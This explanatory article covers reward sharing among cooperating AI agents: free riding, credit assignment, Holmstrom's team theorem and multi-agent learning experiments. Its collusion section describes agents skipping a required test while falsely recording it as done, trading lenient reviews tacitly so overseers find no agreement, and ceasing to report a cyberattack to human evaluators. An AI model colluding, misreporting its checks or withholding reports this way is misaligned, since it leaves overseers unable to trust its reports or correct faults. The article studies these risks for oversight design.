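# Reward sharing among cooperating AI agents: individual credit, detecting faulty members, and collusion against overseers

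## What it means for AI agents to share a reward

Reward sharing means rewarding each member of a team according to how the whole team does. Economists have long studied it in firms and partnerships, where people share money. In artificial intelligence, the members are programs and the reward is a number that training tries to increase. Developers now run very large teams of these programs. The group of AI agents that produced OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, had around 10,000 members working at once (Zarov, Course and colleagues, *Avalon-M1*, 2026). Nobody reads everything that 10,000 agents write, so whoever set them to work has to rely on tests and the agents' own reports, and how the agents earn reward affects both.

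An agent here is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions. For an agent built on a language model, the actions are pieces of text, including messages to other agents and commands to software tools. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. A reward is a number that scores the outcome. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error. The agent acts, and the training procedure computes the reward and adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more probable.

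The overseer is the person, organisation or system that sets the agents' task and rewards and tries to determine how they did the work. Economists and some AI researchers call the overseer the "principal". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the word for the actor on whose behalf an agent acts.

### Individual, shared and mixed rewards

An individual reward depends only on the agent's own result. A shared reward depends on the team's result and goes to every member. A mixed reward is a weighted sum of the two:

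r_i′ = (1 − a) r_i + a × (team average)

Here r_i is the individual reward of agent i, the team average is the mean of the members' individual rewards, and r_i′ is the reward agent i finally receives. The sharing weight a lies between 0 and 1. At 0 each agent gets only what it earned, and at 1 all members get the same amount.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used this formula to train a team of five agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. The researchers called the weight "team spirit". They wanted it to end up at 1, since only the team's victory mattered, but they began training at 0.3 and raised it later. They started low because an untrained agent that is rewarded for a teammate's good move has more trouble learning which of its own moves were good.

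Other versions change the terms of the sum. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, add a third term for the average of a whole population that contains several teams. *COSAC* (2026) describes four small language models that answer science questions in turn, with a reward that blends each agent's own correctness with whether the team agrees on the correct answer. (Its weight runs the other way, so that 1 means fully individual.)

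Suppose four coding agents each write one part of a program. Each agent gets a reward of 1 if its part passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Three parts pass and one fails, so the team's average reward is 0.75.

| Rule | Each sound agent gets | The faulty agent gets | The faulty agent's gain from fixing its part | Each teammate's gain from that fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual (a = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
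| Mixed (a = 0.5) | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Shared (a = 1) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every rule pays out a total of 3, and the rules differ only in how they divide it. The gap between a sound agent's reward and the faulty one's is 1 − a, so an overseer who saw only the final rewards could easily pick out the faulty agent at a = 0 but could not at a = 1. Sharing also changes who has an incentive to repair the fault. At a = 0 the faulty agent has a strong incentive and its teammates have none, while at a = 1 all four have the same modest incentive.

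All this assumes that the overseer can test each part separately. If the fault appears only when the parts run together, all four individual rewards are 1, and only the team's result shows that something is wrong.

"The team's result" need not be an average, either. If the program is worth something only when all four parts work, a shared reward gives every member 0 until the faulty part is fixed and 1 afterwards. At the other extreme, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, count a team as successful if at least one member reaches the right answer. They rejected a sum because it would make a larger team worth more just for being larger, and an average because it would encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then argue towards a consensus. Zarov and colleagues do use a sum. So two experiments can both use a "shared reward" and still give a weak member quite different incentives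 to improve.

An agent free rides when it contributes less because others bear the loss while it keeps the effort it saves. Suppose that fixing the faulty part would take 0.4 in effort from the agent that wrote it. That agent would gain 1 from the fix under the individual rule, which justifies the effort, but only 0.25 under the shared average, which does not, although the team as a whole would gain 1. Economists have proved a similar general theorem for teams that divide up everything they produce. Free riding can happen under individual rewards too. In the Cleanup game that Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) use in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if some agent spends time cleaning a river. An agent with a purely individual reward does best by staying in the orchard while others clean.

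Training can produce a free rider called a lazy agent, which learns to contribute almost nothing because it receives the shared reward anyway. Whether this happens depends partly on credit assignment, the process of working out how much each agent or action contributed to a result. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) points out that in teams of language models with different functions, it is often unclear which agent caused a success or failure. Flat credit gives every member the same training signal without estimating individual contributions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes several methods that broadcast one team reward in this way, and lists one method's failure to directly address free riding as a limitation.

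### Same goal, same model, same instructions

People often confuse a shared reward with other things that members of a team may have in common. An experiment by Jha and colleagues separates them. They gave each of four copies of a small language model one private number. The team had to return all four numbers in ascending order, so at least one agent needed to hear from all the others. In one version every agent received the team's reward, while in the other each agent earned reward only if its own submitted list was correct. Both versions started from the same model, with a success rate of 1.6%. After training, the teams with the shared reward succeeded on 93% of problems and the teams with individual rewards on 13%.

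Agents can be copies of one model without sharing a reward. The agents in the failing version were copies, but an agent's number could help only its teammates, and training taught many agents to read the others' numbers first and eventually never to send their own. Conversely, agents with separate parameters can share one training signal, as in MAGRPO, an earlier method that Jha and colleagues mention.

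Instructions did not make up for the missing shared reward either. Both versions used identical prompts, which told the agents that they all shared the same reward and that there was "no individual-correctness bonus". Training nonetheless gave the individually rewarded agents such a bonus, and their behaviour followed the training rather than the prompt.

Each individually rewarded agent wanted a correct list, which one could loosely call a common goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes symmetric goals, as when two agents both want a prize that only one can win, from identical preferences, as when a team wins a prize together or not at all. A fully shared reward makes the agents' payoffs identical in the second sense. This does not imply that the agents share beliefs, or that they will care about the team in situations that training did not cover. Radke and colleagues use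 "common interest" to mean that agents share rewards, whatever their views.

The sorting result comes from one training run per version and a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the effect depends on the task. When the same researchers had agents search a maze that any one of them could solve alone, the agents did about equally well with individual and shared rewards. Still, the sorting result is a convincing demonstration that the reward can matter when the model and prompt stay fixed.

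### Rewards in training and payoffs in a prompt

The word "reward" also covers two quite different actions by an overseer, changing the model and giving it something to read.

The training procedure in *s3* shows how the change comes about. Eight separate teams attempt the same problem. The procedure takes each team's reward, subtracts the average of the eight, and divides by their standard deviation. If two teams succeed with a reward of 1 and six fail with 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each successful team gets a signal of about +1.7 and each failed team about −0.6. (The procedure also slightly reduces successful teams' rewards for the text they generate, which this calculation leaves out.) It then applies each team's signal to every word its members generated, making text from successful teams more probable and text from failed teams less probable. Because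 credit is flat, a member of a successful team who wrote nothing useful gets the same +1.7 as the member who solved the problem. After training, the habits persist without further reward because they are in the model's parameters.

A payoff described at deployment does not change the model's parameters. If the prompt says that the agents will split a bonus, for example, the model responds to that text as it responds to any other. Zarov and colleagues used both training rewards and described payoffs. They trained a model on collective rewards, in teams of a manager and up to eight specialists, and at intervals tested a saved version in games whose payoffs were only described to it. One was a public goods game, in which each player decides how much of its endowment to give to a pot that benefits everybody. The average contribution was 81% of the endowment at training step 100, 31% at step 150,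 and 50–53% near the end, while the training reward remained collective throughout. When the game included a stage for punishing other players, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% for every version tested.

The models evidently respond to incentives they only read about, since adding punishment to the game raised contributions. But training on a collective reward did not make models consistently willing to contribute to a common pot described in a prompt. Evidence about how models respond to a described reward therefore can't replace evidence about how they respond to training on one, or vice versa. A model that behaves well when a prompt promises it a share of the team's reward might still become a lazy agent after thousands of rounds of training on such a share. This also complicates comparisons with people. A worker who reads a contract wants the money it promises, but how much a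 promised payoff influences a language model depends on its earlier training.

### Attribution, external reporting and consequences

Accountability within a team has three parts, and a reward rule can affect each of them differently.

Attribution means identifying the member responsible for a particular failure, such as the agent that wrote the faulty part. It is narrower than credit assignment, which covers good results as well as bad and usually produces a number used in training. A team can train on flat credit and still allow attribution if it keeps good records. For example, the training signal in the organisations of Zarov and colleagues ignores who did what, but every agent can read a teammate's full working record.

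External reporting means telling the overseer about a problem, rather than only telling teammates or working around it. A coding agent that spots a faulty part could message the agent that wrote it or rewrite the part itself. Either may save the program, but the overseer won't learn that one member produces faulty work. Under the mixed-reward formula, sharing rewards can discourage reporting. Suppose the tests miss the fault, so all four agents are due to receive 1. A teammate who reports the fault before the overseer assigns rewards lowers the average to 0.75 and loses a/4, which is 0 under individual rewards (a = 0) and 0.25 under fully shared rewards (a = 1). If there is still time to repair the fault, or if it would reduce the team's rewards more later, reporting it doesn't hurt the teammate and may even increase its reward.

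During training, AI agents can come to review each other's work more often while reporting problems outside the team less often. In a training run by Zarov and colleagues, the share of organisations in which one member reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. In a separate test, where other agents pressed the model to join a cyberattack, the share of runs in which an agent alerted the human evaluators fell from 77% to zero. The two results come from different settings, and the researchers did not isolate a cause, but they suspect that the lack of any reward for external reporting contributed.

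Consequences are whatever happens to the member afterwards, such as a lower reward, a correction or removal from the team. They need not follow from attribution. The manager agent in those organisations can fire a specialist, but the training procedure applies the same signal to everything the members wrote.

### Collusion and the cooperation an overseer wants

Collusion is awkward to define in a team of AI agents because the overseer who builds the team wants its members to cooperate. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) lists the usual elements of collusion as a secret agreement, an intention to work together for mutual benefit, and a benefit that comes at someone else's expense. If nobody outside the group ends up worse off, the agents are merely cooperating. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) treats collusion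 as a coordinated departure from rules to benefit the group at someone else's expense. In *Colosseum* (2026), agents collude when some of them steer the system away from its intended objective while still taking part in the common task.

Secrecy and intention are hard to establish in a program. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that simple systems may have nothing one could call intent, and that agents whose interests coincide can also collude if those interests differ from what the overseer wants. A workable definition of collusion for AI teams is therefore coordination that raises the agents' own payoffs at the expense of the overseer's goal. This coordination can be explicit, where the agents communicate about it, or tacit, where each adapts to what the others do.

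Suppose two coding agents are told to test their own work and then each other's. They agree to skip the second test as redundant, which saves them both effort. If the second test never finds anything, and the overseer wants a working program at low cost, this is good teamwork, even though it breaks a rule. Jha and colleagues deliberately rewarded something similar. Their successful teams earned more for generating less text, and in the sorting task the teams learned to drop repeated messages.

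But the second test may not be redundant. If each test independently misses a tenth of all faults, two tests let through one fault in a hundred and one test lets through one in ten. The agents would then benefit from skipping the second test while the overseer faced ten times the risk of an undetected fault. The overseer may also have wanted the second test as evidence about which agents write faulty code, in which case skipping it does harm even when the program turns out fine. Telling the overseer would make a large difference, because the overseer could then restore the test. Falsely recording it as done takes that chance away.

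The agreement is also a simple side deal, an exchange of favours or payments between agents that the overseer did not set up. Some side deals are harmless, as when two agents swap tasks so that each does the one it is better at. But a promise to pass a teammate's faulty part today in return for the same favour tomorrow is collusion by any of these definitions. The two agents can reach this arrangement without discussing it if each learns that the other returns lenient reviews with lenient reviews, so the overseer could search all their messages and find no agreement.

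## Free riding when a team divides its output

In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz tried to explain why firms have bosses. They began with work that several people do together, such as two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Anyone can weigh what the pair load in a day, but no one can tell from the weight how hard each man lifted, so either can ease off and let the other bear part of the loss. Alchian and Demsetz concluded that such a team needs someone to watch it. The watcher may slack too, so they proposed letting the watcher keep whatever remains after the team is paid (鵜野 2024, *階層組織の失敗*, a Japanese review of this literature).

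When no one monitors a team, each member's only incentive to work is a share of the result, which can be a very weak incentive. 鵜野 retells how the chemical company Du Pont tied pay in its fibres division to the division's profit in 1988. A marketing specialist there compared the plan to turning tenants into homeowners, and said she might cut her advertising budget by 10–20%. If she saved $10,000 and half of it went into a bonus pool split among the division's 20,000 employees, she would receive 25 cents.

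### Holmstrom's theorem

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that no formula for dividing a team's whole output among its members can get all of them to work as hard as they should. The theorem rests on these premises:

- The team has at least two members. Each chooses an effort level that nobody else can see, and bears the cost of that effort alone.
- Output depends only on the members' efforts, without any luck, and rises smoothly with each of them.
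- Each member cares about pay minus the cost of effort, and nothing else.
- Pay can depend only on total output, and the members' pay always adds up to exactly that output. Economists call this a balanced budget.

Effort levels are efficient when they maximize the surplus, which is output minus everyone's costs. They are an equilibrium when no member can gain by changing only their own effort. The theorem is that if efficiency requires some work from every member, no sharing rule makes the efficient effort levels an equilibrium.

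The proof is short for rules under which pay changes smoothly with output. Efficiency requires each member to work until the cost of one more unit of effort equals the output it adds. But each member compares that cost with the increase in their own pay, so they work this much only if they receive all of any extra output. With n members, an extra pound of output would then have to raise total pay by n pounds, but the team has only one extra pound to divide.

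Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, labels this a "fake proof", because a team could choose a rule with sudden jumps in pay. His lecture notes fill in the general argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that the efficient efforts are an equilibrium. Any member could, alone, ease off just enough to lower output by a small amount ε.
2. At the efficient point the last bit of effort costs what it produces, so that member would save about ε in effort.
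3. To deter this, the member's pay must fall by at least about ε when output falls by ε.
4. Pay depends only on output, and output looks the same whoever eased off. All n members' pay must therefore fall by about ε at once, a total of nε.
5. Total pay equals output, which has fallen by only ε. With two or more members this is a contradiction.

In a simple model, a team's output equals the total effort of its members, and an effort of e costs the member who makes it e²/2. At the margin, a unit of effort adds 1 to output and costs e, so the surplus, output minus total cost, is largest when every member's effort is 1. A team of four would then produce 4 at a total cost of 2, leaving a surplus of 2. If the members share output equally, each receives only a quarter of what an extra unit of effort adds, and so stops at an effort of 0.25. The team then produces 1 at a total cost of 0.125, and the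 surplus falls to 0.875.

The general proof is easy to check with these numbers. A member who reduces effort from 1 to 0.9 saves 0.095 in effort cost. To deter all four members from doing this, the rule would have to cut each one's pay by at least that much, or 0.38 in total, but output has fallen by only 0.1. Fixed unequal shares don't help either, because a member with a share of s chooses effort s, and the surplus is highest when all the shares are equal.

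| Members | Effort of each | Total output | Surplus | Efficient surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.875 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.995 | 50 |

With these effort costs, a hundred people sharing equally produce no more than one person working alone. Their total effort cost is lower, though, so the surplus still rises slowly.

### Paying everyone or no one

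Holmstrom's remedy drops the requirement that the members always receive the whole output. Each gets a bonus larger than the cost of efficient effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. In the example, each of the four gets 1 if output reaches 4. A member who puts in effort of 1 while the others do the same nets 0.5 after the cost of that effort. A member who eases off even slightly loses the entire bonus, so the best alternative is to do nothing and get 0. Everyone therefore puts in effort of 1, and the bonuses use up the output exactly.

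The same rule also has an equilibrium in which nobody works. If the other three do nothing, a single member would have to make an effort of 4, at a cost of 8, to earn a bonus of 1. In other equilibria, three members each make an effort of 4/3, at a cost of about 0.89, while the fourth does nothing and collects 1. Rasmusen (1987) notes in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that a member who expects a teammate to slack may slack too or work harder to fill the gap.

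The threat to throw away the output also has to be believable. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, doubts that a team aiming for 100 would throw away an output of 99, since the members would rather tear up the agreement and share what they had produced. They therefore need an outsider who keeps the forfeited output and so has a strong incentive to enforce the agreement. Holmstrom's outsider need not monitor anyone, unlike the boss in Alchian and Demsetz's account, whose role was to monitor the workers. Holmstrom took the outsider's role as a reason why firms with some separation between owners and workers have an advantage over partnerships.

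The remedy is weaker when luck affects output. Suppose chance raises or lowers the team's output by up to 1, with every amount equally likely. A member who cuts effort from 1 to 0.9 then lowers the probability of reaching 4 by only five percentage points, losing 0.05 in expected bonus but saving 0.095 in effort. A bonus of 2 would restore the incentive, but the outsider would then owe 8 whenever the team produced between 4 and 5. Rasmusen's chapter adds that members who are unsure what the target is will slack for the same reason.

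### Objections and exceptions

The outsider may prefer the team to fail. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, suggest that this is why firms use supervision more than Holmstrom's scheme, although supervision costs more. In the example, the outsider earns nothing when the team succeeds. Suppose the outsider makes a side deal that pays one member 1.1 for an effort of 0.9. Output is 3.9, the other three members get nothing, and the outsider clears 2.8. The bribed member clears about 0.7 instead of 0.5. Hiring a second outsider to keep the first one honest creates the same problem with the second. Du Pont's workers had a related worry. According to a union representative, many feared that management would write down assets and so wipe out the year's profit target.

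In a 1989 article that 鵜野 also reviews, Martin Gaynor replied that members who can see the output can punish the outsider. Under the scheme no member has a reason to fall short, so a shortfall is evidence of a bribe, and the members can dismiss the outsider. Even if they find out late, competition among managers for the job could deter cheating. But a shortfall proves a bribe only if luck doesn't affect output, and dismissal deters only an outsider who would lose more from being dismissed than the bribe is worth.

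If its members dislike risk, a team can discourage free riding and still keep its whole output. Rasmusen's 1987 article replaces the forfeit with a lottery, which the team holds only if output falls short. In the "scapegoat" version, one member chosen at random pays a fine, and the others divide it along with the output. In the "massacre" version, everyone pays except one member, who takes everything. On average, each of four identical members still receives a quarter of the output, so people indifferent to risk would treat the lottery like equal shares and free ride as before. People who dislike risk will work to avoid the lottery if they dislike it strongly enough or have enough to lose. Rasmusen proves that if any rule that divides the whole output works, the massacre does too, because it is the riskiest. But he assumes that output never falls short through bad luck. If it did, hard-working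 teams would sometimes have to hold the lottery, and he concedes that the massacre might then lose its advantage.

The theorem also describes a single round of work. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) treats cooperation over many rounds as another solution, with bonuses that people honour because they want the arrangement to continue. The four-member example shows why this can work even with equal shares. Suppose the members agree to work at 1 until output falls short, and at 0.25 from then on. A member who cheats gains about 0.28 once, then loses about 0.28 in every later round, and so gains nothing overall as long as each round has at least an even chance of leading to another. Members may also hide things other than their effort. In professional cycling, the paper's example, riders know more about their own fitness than their managers do. The sprinter Mark Cavendish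 complained that his team had worked for an unwell leader on a day when Cavendish was strong.

In some work a single bad part ruins the whole. Rauh, in *The O-ring theory of the firm*, which takes its name from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, argues that such work has no free-rider problem, because shirkers can't hide behind their colleagues. Suppose that a four-part program is worth 4 if every part works and nothing otherwise, and that each part costs its author 0.5. If the authors split the 4 equally, anyone who skips their part loses 1 to save 0.5. The theorem doesn't apply, since output no longer rises smoothly with effort. (A member who expects a teammate to shirk still has no reason to work, so there is again an equilibrium in which nobody does.)

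Honest mistakes raise the bonus needed to motivate such teams, especially large ones. If a careful member produces a sound part 95% of the time, a team of four succeeds 81% of the time and a team of a hundred 0.6% of the time. To justify an effort of 0.5, the bonus for success must be at least 0.61 per member in the small team and about 84 in the large one. In Rauh's model too, the necessary bonus eventually rises sharply as the team grows if the overseer sees only the team's output, but it shrinks if the overseer can check each member's output.

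An overseer doesn't need to check everyone separately, however, to escape the theorem. *Joint Production in Teams* considers n members, where member i makes a(i) separate choices and the overseer measures m separate outputs. Full division, efficient effort and limits on fines are then generally compatible if and only if

(sum of all a(i)) / (n − 1) < m.

With four members who each choose one effort level, the left side is 4/3, so two measurements are enough. When the overseer sees only the total, any member could have caused a shortfall. A second measurement will usually clear at least one of them, who can safely receive what the others forfeit. This may be the most useful exception for someone supervising a team of coding agents, because tests of a program's different functions are measurements of this kind.

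### Team pay in a garment factory

Holmstrom compared a team with an ideal, which leaves open whether real people produce less under team pay than under individual pay. *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity* (Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan, 2003) studied a garment plant that switched from individual to team pay over three years. Workers had earned individual piece rates, a fixed sum for each item they completed. In the new teams they earned a group piece rate, which depended on what the team completed.

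Adopting teams raised productivity by 14% on average, although free riding alone should have lowered it. The earliest teams improved most, and the gain shrank as more of the workforce joined. Among teams with the same average ability, those with a wider spread of ability produced more. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that members learned from one another and bargained over how hard to work.

The plant did not assign workers to teams at random. The most productive workers tended to join first, many of them at a loss in earnings, which suggests that they valued teamwork for its own sake. The plant also changed both how people worked and how it paid them, and the researchers think that teams used collaborative skills that individual sewing did not. The 14% therefore reflects the combined effect of these changes, including any peer pressure, and the teams may still have put in less effort than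 would have been efficient. But the study is good evidence against assuming that free riding will outweigh the benefits of teamwork.

### Rewards that need not be divided

Partners have to divide money because a pound paid to one of them can't also be paid to the others. A training reward is a number in a calculation, so an overseer can give every agent the same reward in full.

Suppose the four members of the example are AI agents, and each one's reward is the team's whole output minus the cost of its own effort. One more unit of effort now brings the agent 1 instead of 0.25, so each agent works at the efficient level. Before costs, the rewards add up to 16 for an output of 4. A firm that paid its members this way would go bankrupt, but nobody has to fund training rewards. Rasmusen's chapter traces Holmstrom's impossibility result to the balanced budget, under which "not every agent" can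 receive the entire gain from its own extra effort. In training every agent can, so the result does not carry over. A forfeited training reward also goes to no one, so no outsider has a motive to make the team fail.

Dividing the reward does no harm when the agent gives up nothing by making an effort. A quarter of a large reward is still more than a quarter of a small one, so the best policy stays the same. The training procedure of Jha and colleagues would cancel the division, because it rescales rewards by their standard deviation.

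Agents will free ride as people do, then, only if each one loses something by working and receives too small a share of the benefit. An overseer can easily create both conditions by accident. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token uses computing power. To save computing power, the overseer might subtract a small amount from an agent's reward for every token it writes. In the earlier example, the coding agent's repair was worth 1 to the team, and the agent lost 0.4 by making it. That 0.4 could now be the total deduction for the tokens it writes.

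| What each agent receives | The agent's gain from the repair |
|---|---|
| Team average, minus the agent's own token charge | 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15 |
| Team total, minus the agent's own token charge | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Team average, after subtracting all token charges from the team's total | (1 − 0.4) / 4 = 0.15 |

An agent will leave the fault alone if its reward is the team average minus a charge for its own tokens. The overseer can prevent this by basing the reward on the team total or by charging the tokens to the whole team. Under any of these rules, a charge that exceeds the real cost of computing can still discourage useful work.

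Output is again fully divided when agents share something scarce. If several companies' agents do a job together and the companies split the client's fee, each company faces the incentives in Holmstrom's theorem. So do the agents, to the extent that their training or instructions lead them to pursue their own company's profit. A client who owes nothing for a failed job might gain from the failure, as Eswaran and Kotwal feared. Rasmusen's lotteries would help little if training had made the agents maximise average profit, because they would then be indifferent to risk.

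Agents can also end up contributing little because the learning signal is weak, even when they gain nothing by it. If the contributions of n agents under flat credit vary independently and by the same amount, each agent's work accounts for only 1/n of the variance in the team's total, or 1% in a team of a hundred. Useful work by one agent will often coincide with a teammate's blunder, and training then makes the useful work less likely. These errors average out over enough attempts, but if training ends too soon, the team may still have a lazy agent.

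All-or-nothing rewards are especially hard to learn from at the start. In Holmstrom's scheme, agents that begin near zero effort get nothing even if one of them tries a little harder, so they can remain stuck in the equilibrium where nobody works. In the sorting experiment of Jha and colleagues, the initial success rate was 1.6%. If the attempts were independent and the problems equally hard, all eight teams attempting a problem would have failed it about 88% of the time, leaving no difference between teams to learn from. The teams with a shared reward still learned the task, so rare successes can be enough to get training started, but a team that never succeeds by chance gets no signal from an all-or-nothing reward.

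## Shared and individual rewards compared in learning agents

An overseer who decides to share rewards must also decide how much to share. The simplest setting for studying this is the public goods game. Suppose n agents start with one unit each, and each unit contributed to a common pot returns m units to every agent, including the contributor. Contributing helps the group if nm is greater than 1, but the contributor gets back less than it gave if m is less than 1. With five agents and m = 0.5, contributing one unit returns 2.5 units to the group, of which the contributor receives 0.5.

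### The sharing weight at which contributing pays

Now give the agents the mixed reward, with sharing weight a. When one agent contributes another unit, its individual reward changes by m − 1. The team average changes by m − 1/n, because everyone gains m and one of the n members pays 1. The agent's mixed reward therefore changes by

(1 − a)(m − 1) + a(m − 1/n) = m − 1 + a(1 − 1/n),

which is positive when

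a > (1 − m) / (1 − 1/n).

For five agents and m = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. An agent loses 0.1 on each unit it gives at a = 0.5 and gains 0.3 at a = 1. The threshold does not depend on how much the other agents give, so an agent does best to give everything when a is above it and nothing when a is below it.

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) express the same condition in terms of the share of its own reward that an agent keeps, 1 − a(1 − 1/n). Contributing increases an agent's reward after mixing when this share is less than m. A contribution raises everyone's individual reward by m, so the contributor gains m however the rewards are mixed, but the contribution is deducted from its reward only in proportion to the share it keeps.

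The effect of team size depends on whether a contribution can benefit more members without each of them benefiting less. A useful warning can help everyone who reads it, whereas a fixed sum of money has to be split into smaller shares as the team grows.

| Members | Threshold if each member gets 0.5 per unit | Threshold if the members split 2.5 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
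| 10 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) defines the largest share of their rewards that agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate. It predicts that this share will fall as more players join, other things being equal, which matches the right-hand column.

Returns may also diminish as contributions grow, in which case moderate sharing can produce moderate cooperation. Suppose that with five agents, the first half-unit from each returns 0.8 per unit to every agent, and anything beyond that returns 0.5. The thresholds for a are then 0.25 and 0.625, so at a = 0.4 each agent gives half of what it has.

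Willis and colleagues looked for such thresholds in games where agents learn by moving around a map. In one game, apples grow back only if some remain in the patch. Under individual rewards, groups of two to four agents kept the patch productive in all five training runs, but groups of five to seven depleted it. An agent gets the full reward for each apple it picks, but the whole group shares the loss of future apples, so each agent's share of that loss shrinks as the group grows.

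The researchers then raised the amount of sharing in steps as training continued. In a seven-agent apple-harvesting game, the group's average total rose from 295 when each agent kept 33% of its own reward (a ≈ 0.78) to 540 when each kept 29% (a ≈ 0.82). Sharing more brought no further improvement. The agents had trained longer by each step, which may explain some of the jump, but a threshold would produce this pattern of sudden improvement followed by a plateau.

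### Why full sharing can do worse than partial sharing

Experiments by Radke and colleagues in 2022 suggested that incentives are not all that matters, so an overseer cannot simply set a to 1. They trained six agents on Cleanup, a game of apple picking and river cleaning, and varied how many agents shared a reward. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than a single team of six, and far more than six individuals.

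The best combination was four pickers and two cleaners, which the small teams tended to find. The team of six usually ended up with four cleaners and two pickers. In a typical run with individual rewards, one agent cleaned and the other five free-rode.

In their 2023 experiments, Radke and colleagues kept the six agents in three pairs. Each agent's reward was a weighted sum of its own apples, its pair's average and the average of all six. They tried all 21 combinations of weights in steps of 0.2. The table shows four of these combinations, with the roles the agents took in a typical run.

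| Own weight | Pair weight | Whole-group weight | Average reward | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230 | Four clean, two pick |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 306 | Two clean, four pick |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299 | Two clean, four pick |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 250 | Fewer than two clean full-time |

The mix of 0.2 and 0.8, which is the mixed reward with a = 0.8, beat full sharing by a third. The other mixes in the top five all gave the pair a weight of at least 0.6.

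Full sharing gives no agent a reason to hold the group back. The agents failed to find the best division of labour because of how they learned. With full sharing, an apple is worth a sixth of a point to every agent, whoever picks it. The surplus cleaners were already collecting a steady reward from the two pickers' apples, so they had little signal to start picking too. Giving a weight of 0.2 to an agent's own apples makes an apple worth a third of a point to its picker, twice as much as before. That was enough to get two more agents to pick, while the other two still earned enough from their teammates' apples to keep cleaning.

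*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) explains why medium-sized teams are often best. In its simplest example, an agent can collect a reward only after some agent has flipped a switch in another place. An agent working alone gets nothing when it flips the switch, so it has trouble learning that the switch matters. An agent that shares rewards gets something at that moment if a teammate is collecting. If each teammate is at the reward a quarter of the time, the chance that at least one is there is 25% in a team of two, 68% in a team of five and over 99% in a team of twenty.

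But in the team of twenty, an agent that wandered off would get a reward almost as often, because someone else would usually have flipped the switch. Rewards become more frequent as the team grows, but the average reward approaches a fixed value whatever any single agent does, and the researchers prove that the information it carries about an agent's actions falls towards zero.

In a four-place version of the game, one agent achieved 25% of the best possible reward and a team of two achieved 67%. Adding more agents brought diminishing returns. In Cleanup, teams of two and four did best. A team of six trained three cleaners, two of which tended to clean the same stretch of river. In a survival game where agents had to gather both food and water, a single agent learned nothing useful, and teams of two to four did best.

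These sizes are not a general rule for AI teams, because each agent in the experiments learned its own policy from its own experience. Developers often train one language model on every member's experience instead, as Zarov and colleagues do with flat credit, and that model has far more examples from which to average out the noise.

Learning agents also don't always follow their incentives. In another part of the 2022 work, Radke and colleagues had 30 agents play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can give up some reward to give the other a larger one. The agents belonged to five teams, shared rewards only within their own team, and could see which team their opponent came from. When giving up 1 gave the other player 2, they helped teammates and refused outsiders. When it gave the other player 5, they helped outsiders too, although this reduced their own team's reward and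 brought no direct return. The researchers suspect that the strong positive signal from helping teammates carried over to outsiders. From the threshold for *a*, an overseer can tell when contributing increases an agent's reward, but not exactly when agents will learn to contribute.

### When agents must pool what they know

The experiments of Jha and colleagues (November 2026) compare the two reward rules in language models. In their sorting task, where each of four agents holds one number of the list, the shared reward was

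R = S × (1 − 0.25 × tokens the team generated / the team's token allowance),

where S is 1 if at least one member gave the correct list and 0 otherwise. A successful team that used half its allowance received 0.875, and one that used all of it received 0.75. The researchers did not charge failed teams for tokens, since that would have rewarded them for giving up early.

Under the individual rule, each agent was rewarded for its own correct list, minus the same deduction. The success rate was 13%, compared with 93% for shared rewards. Another control group learned by imitating successful teams, without reinforcement learning, and reached 35%, so having good examples to copy was not enough. These agents also copied the redundant messages in successful attempts and learned nothing from failures.

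The training records show how the individual rule failed. At the start, about 20% of agents read their messages before sending their own number. With shared rewards, this fell to 0.4%, and nearly every agent learned to broadcast its number once, immediately. With individual rewards, it rose to 48%, and by the end 85% of teams had at least one member that sent nothing. About three quarters of failed teams had an agent that never sent a message.

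Late in training under individual rewards, silent agents gave the correct list more often than agents that sent messages (5.6% versus 1.8% of the time), but a team with a silent member succeeded about 6 percentage points less often. These agents do not seem to have planned to stay silent. Their written reasoning mentioned reward or credit in only 1% of turns, and in nearly half of their turns they planned to send their number. Many read a teammate's message first and then never sent their number. Training reinforced whatever behavior accompanied a correct answer, so it could produce free riding without any agent deciding to do it.

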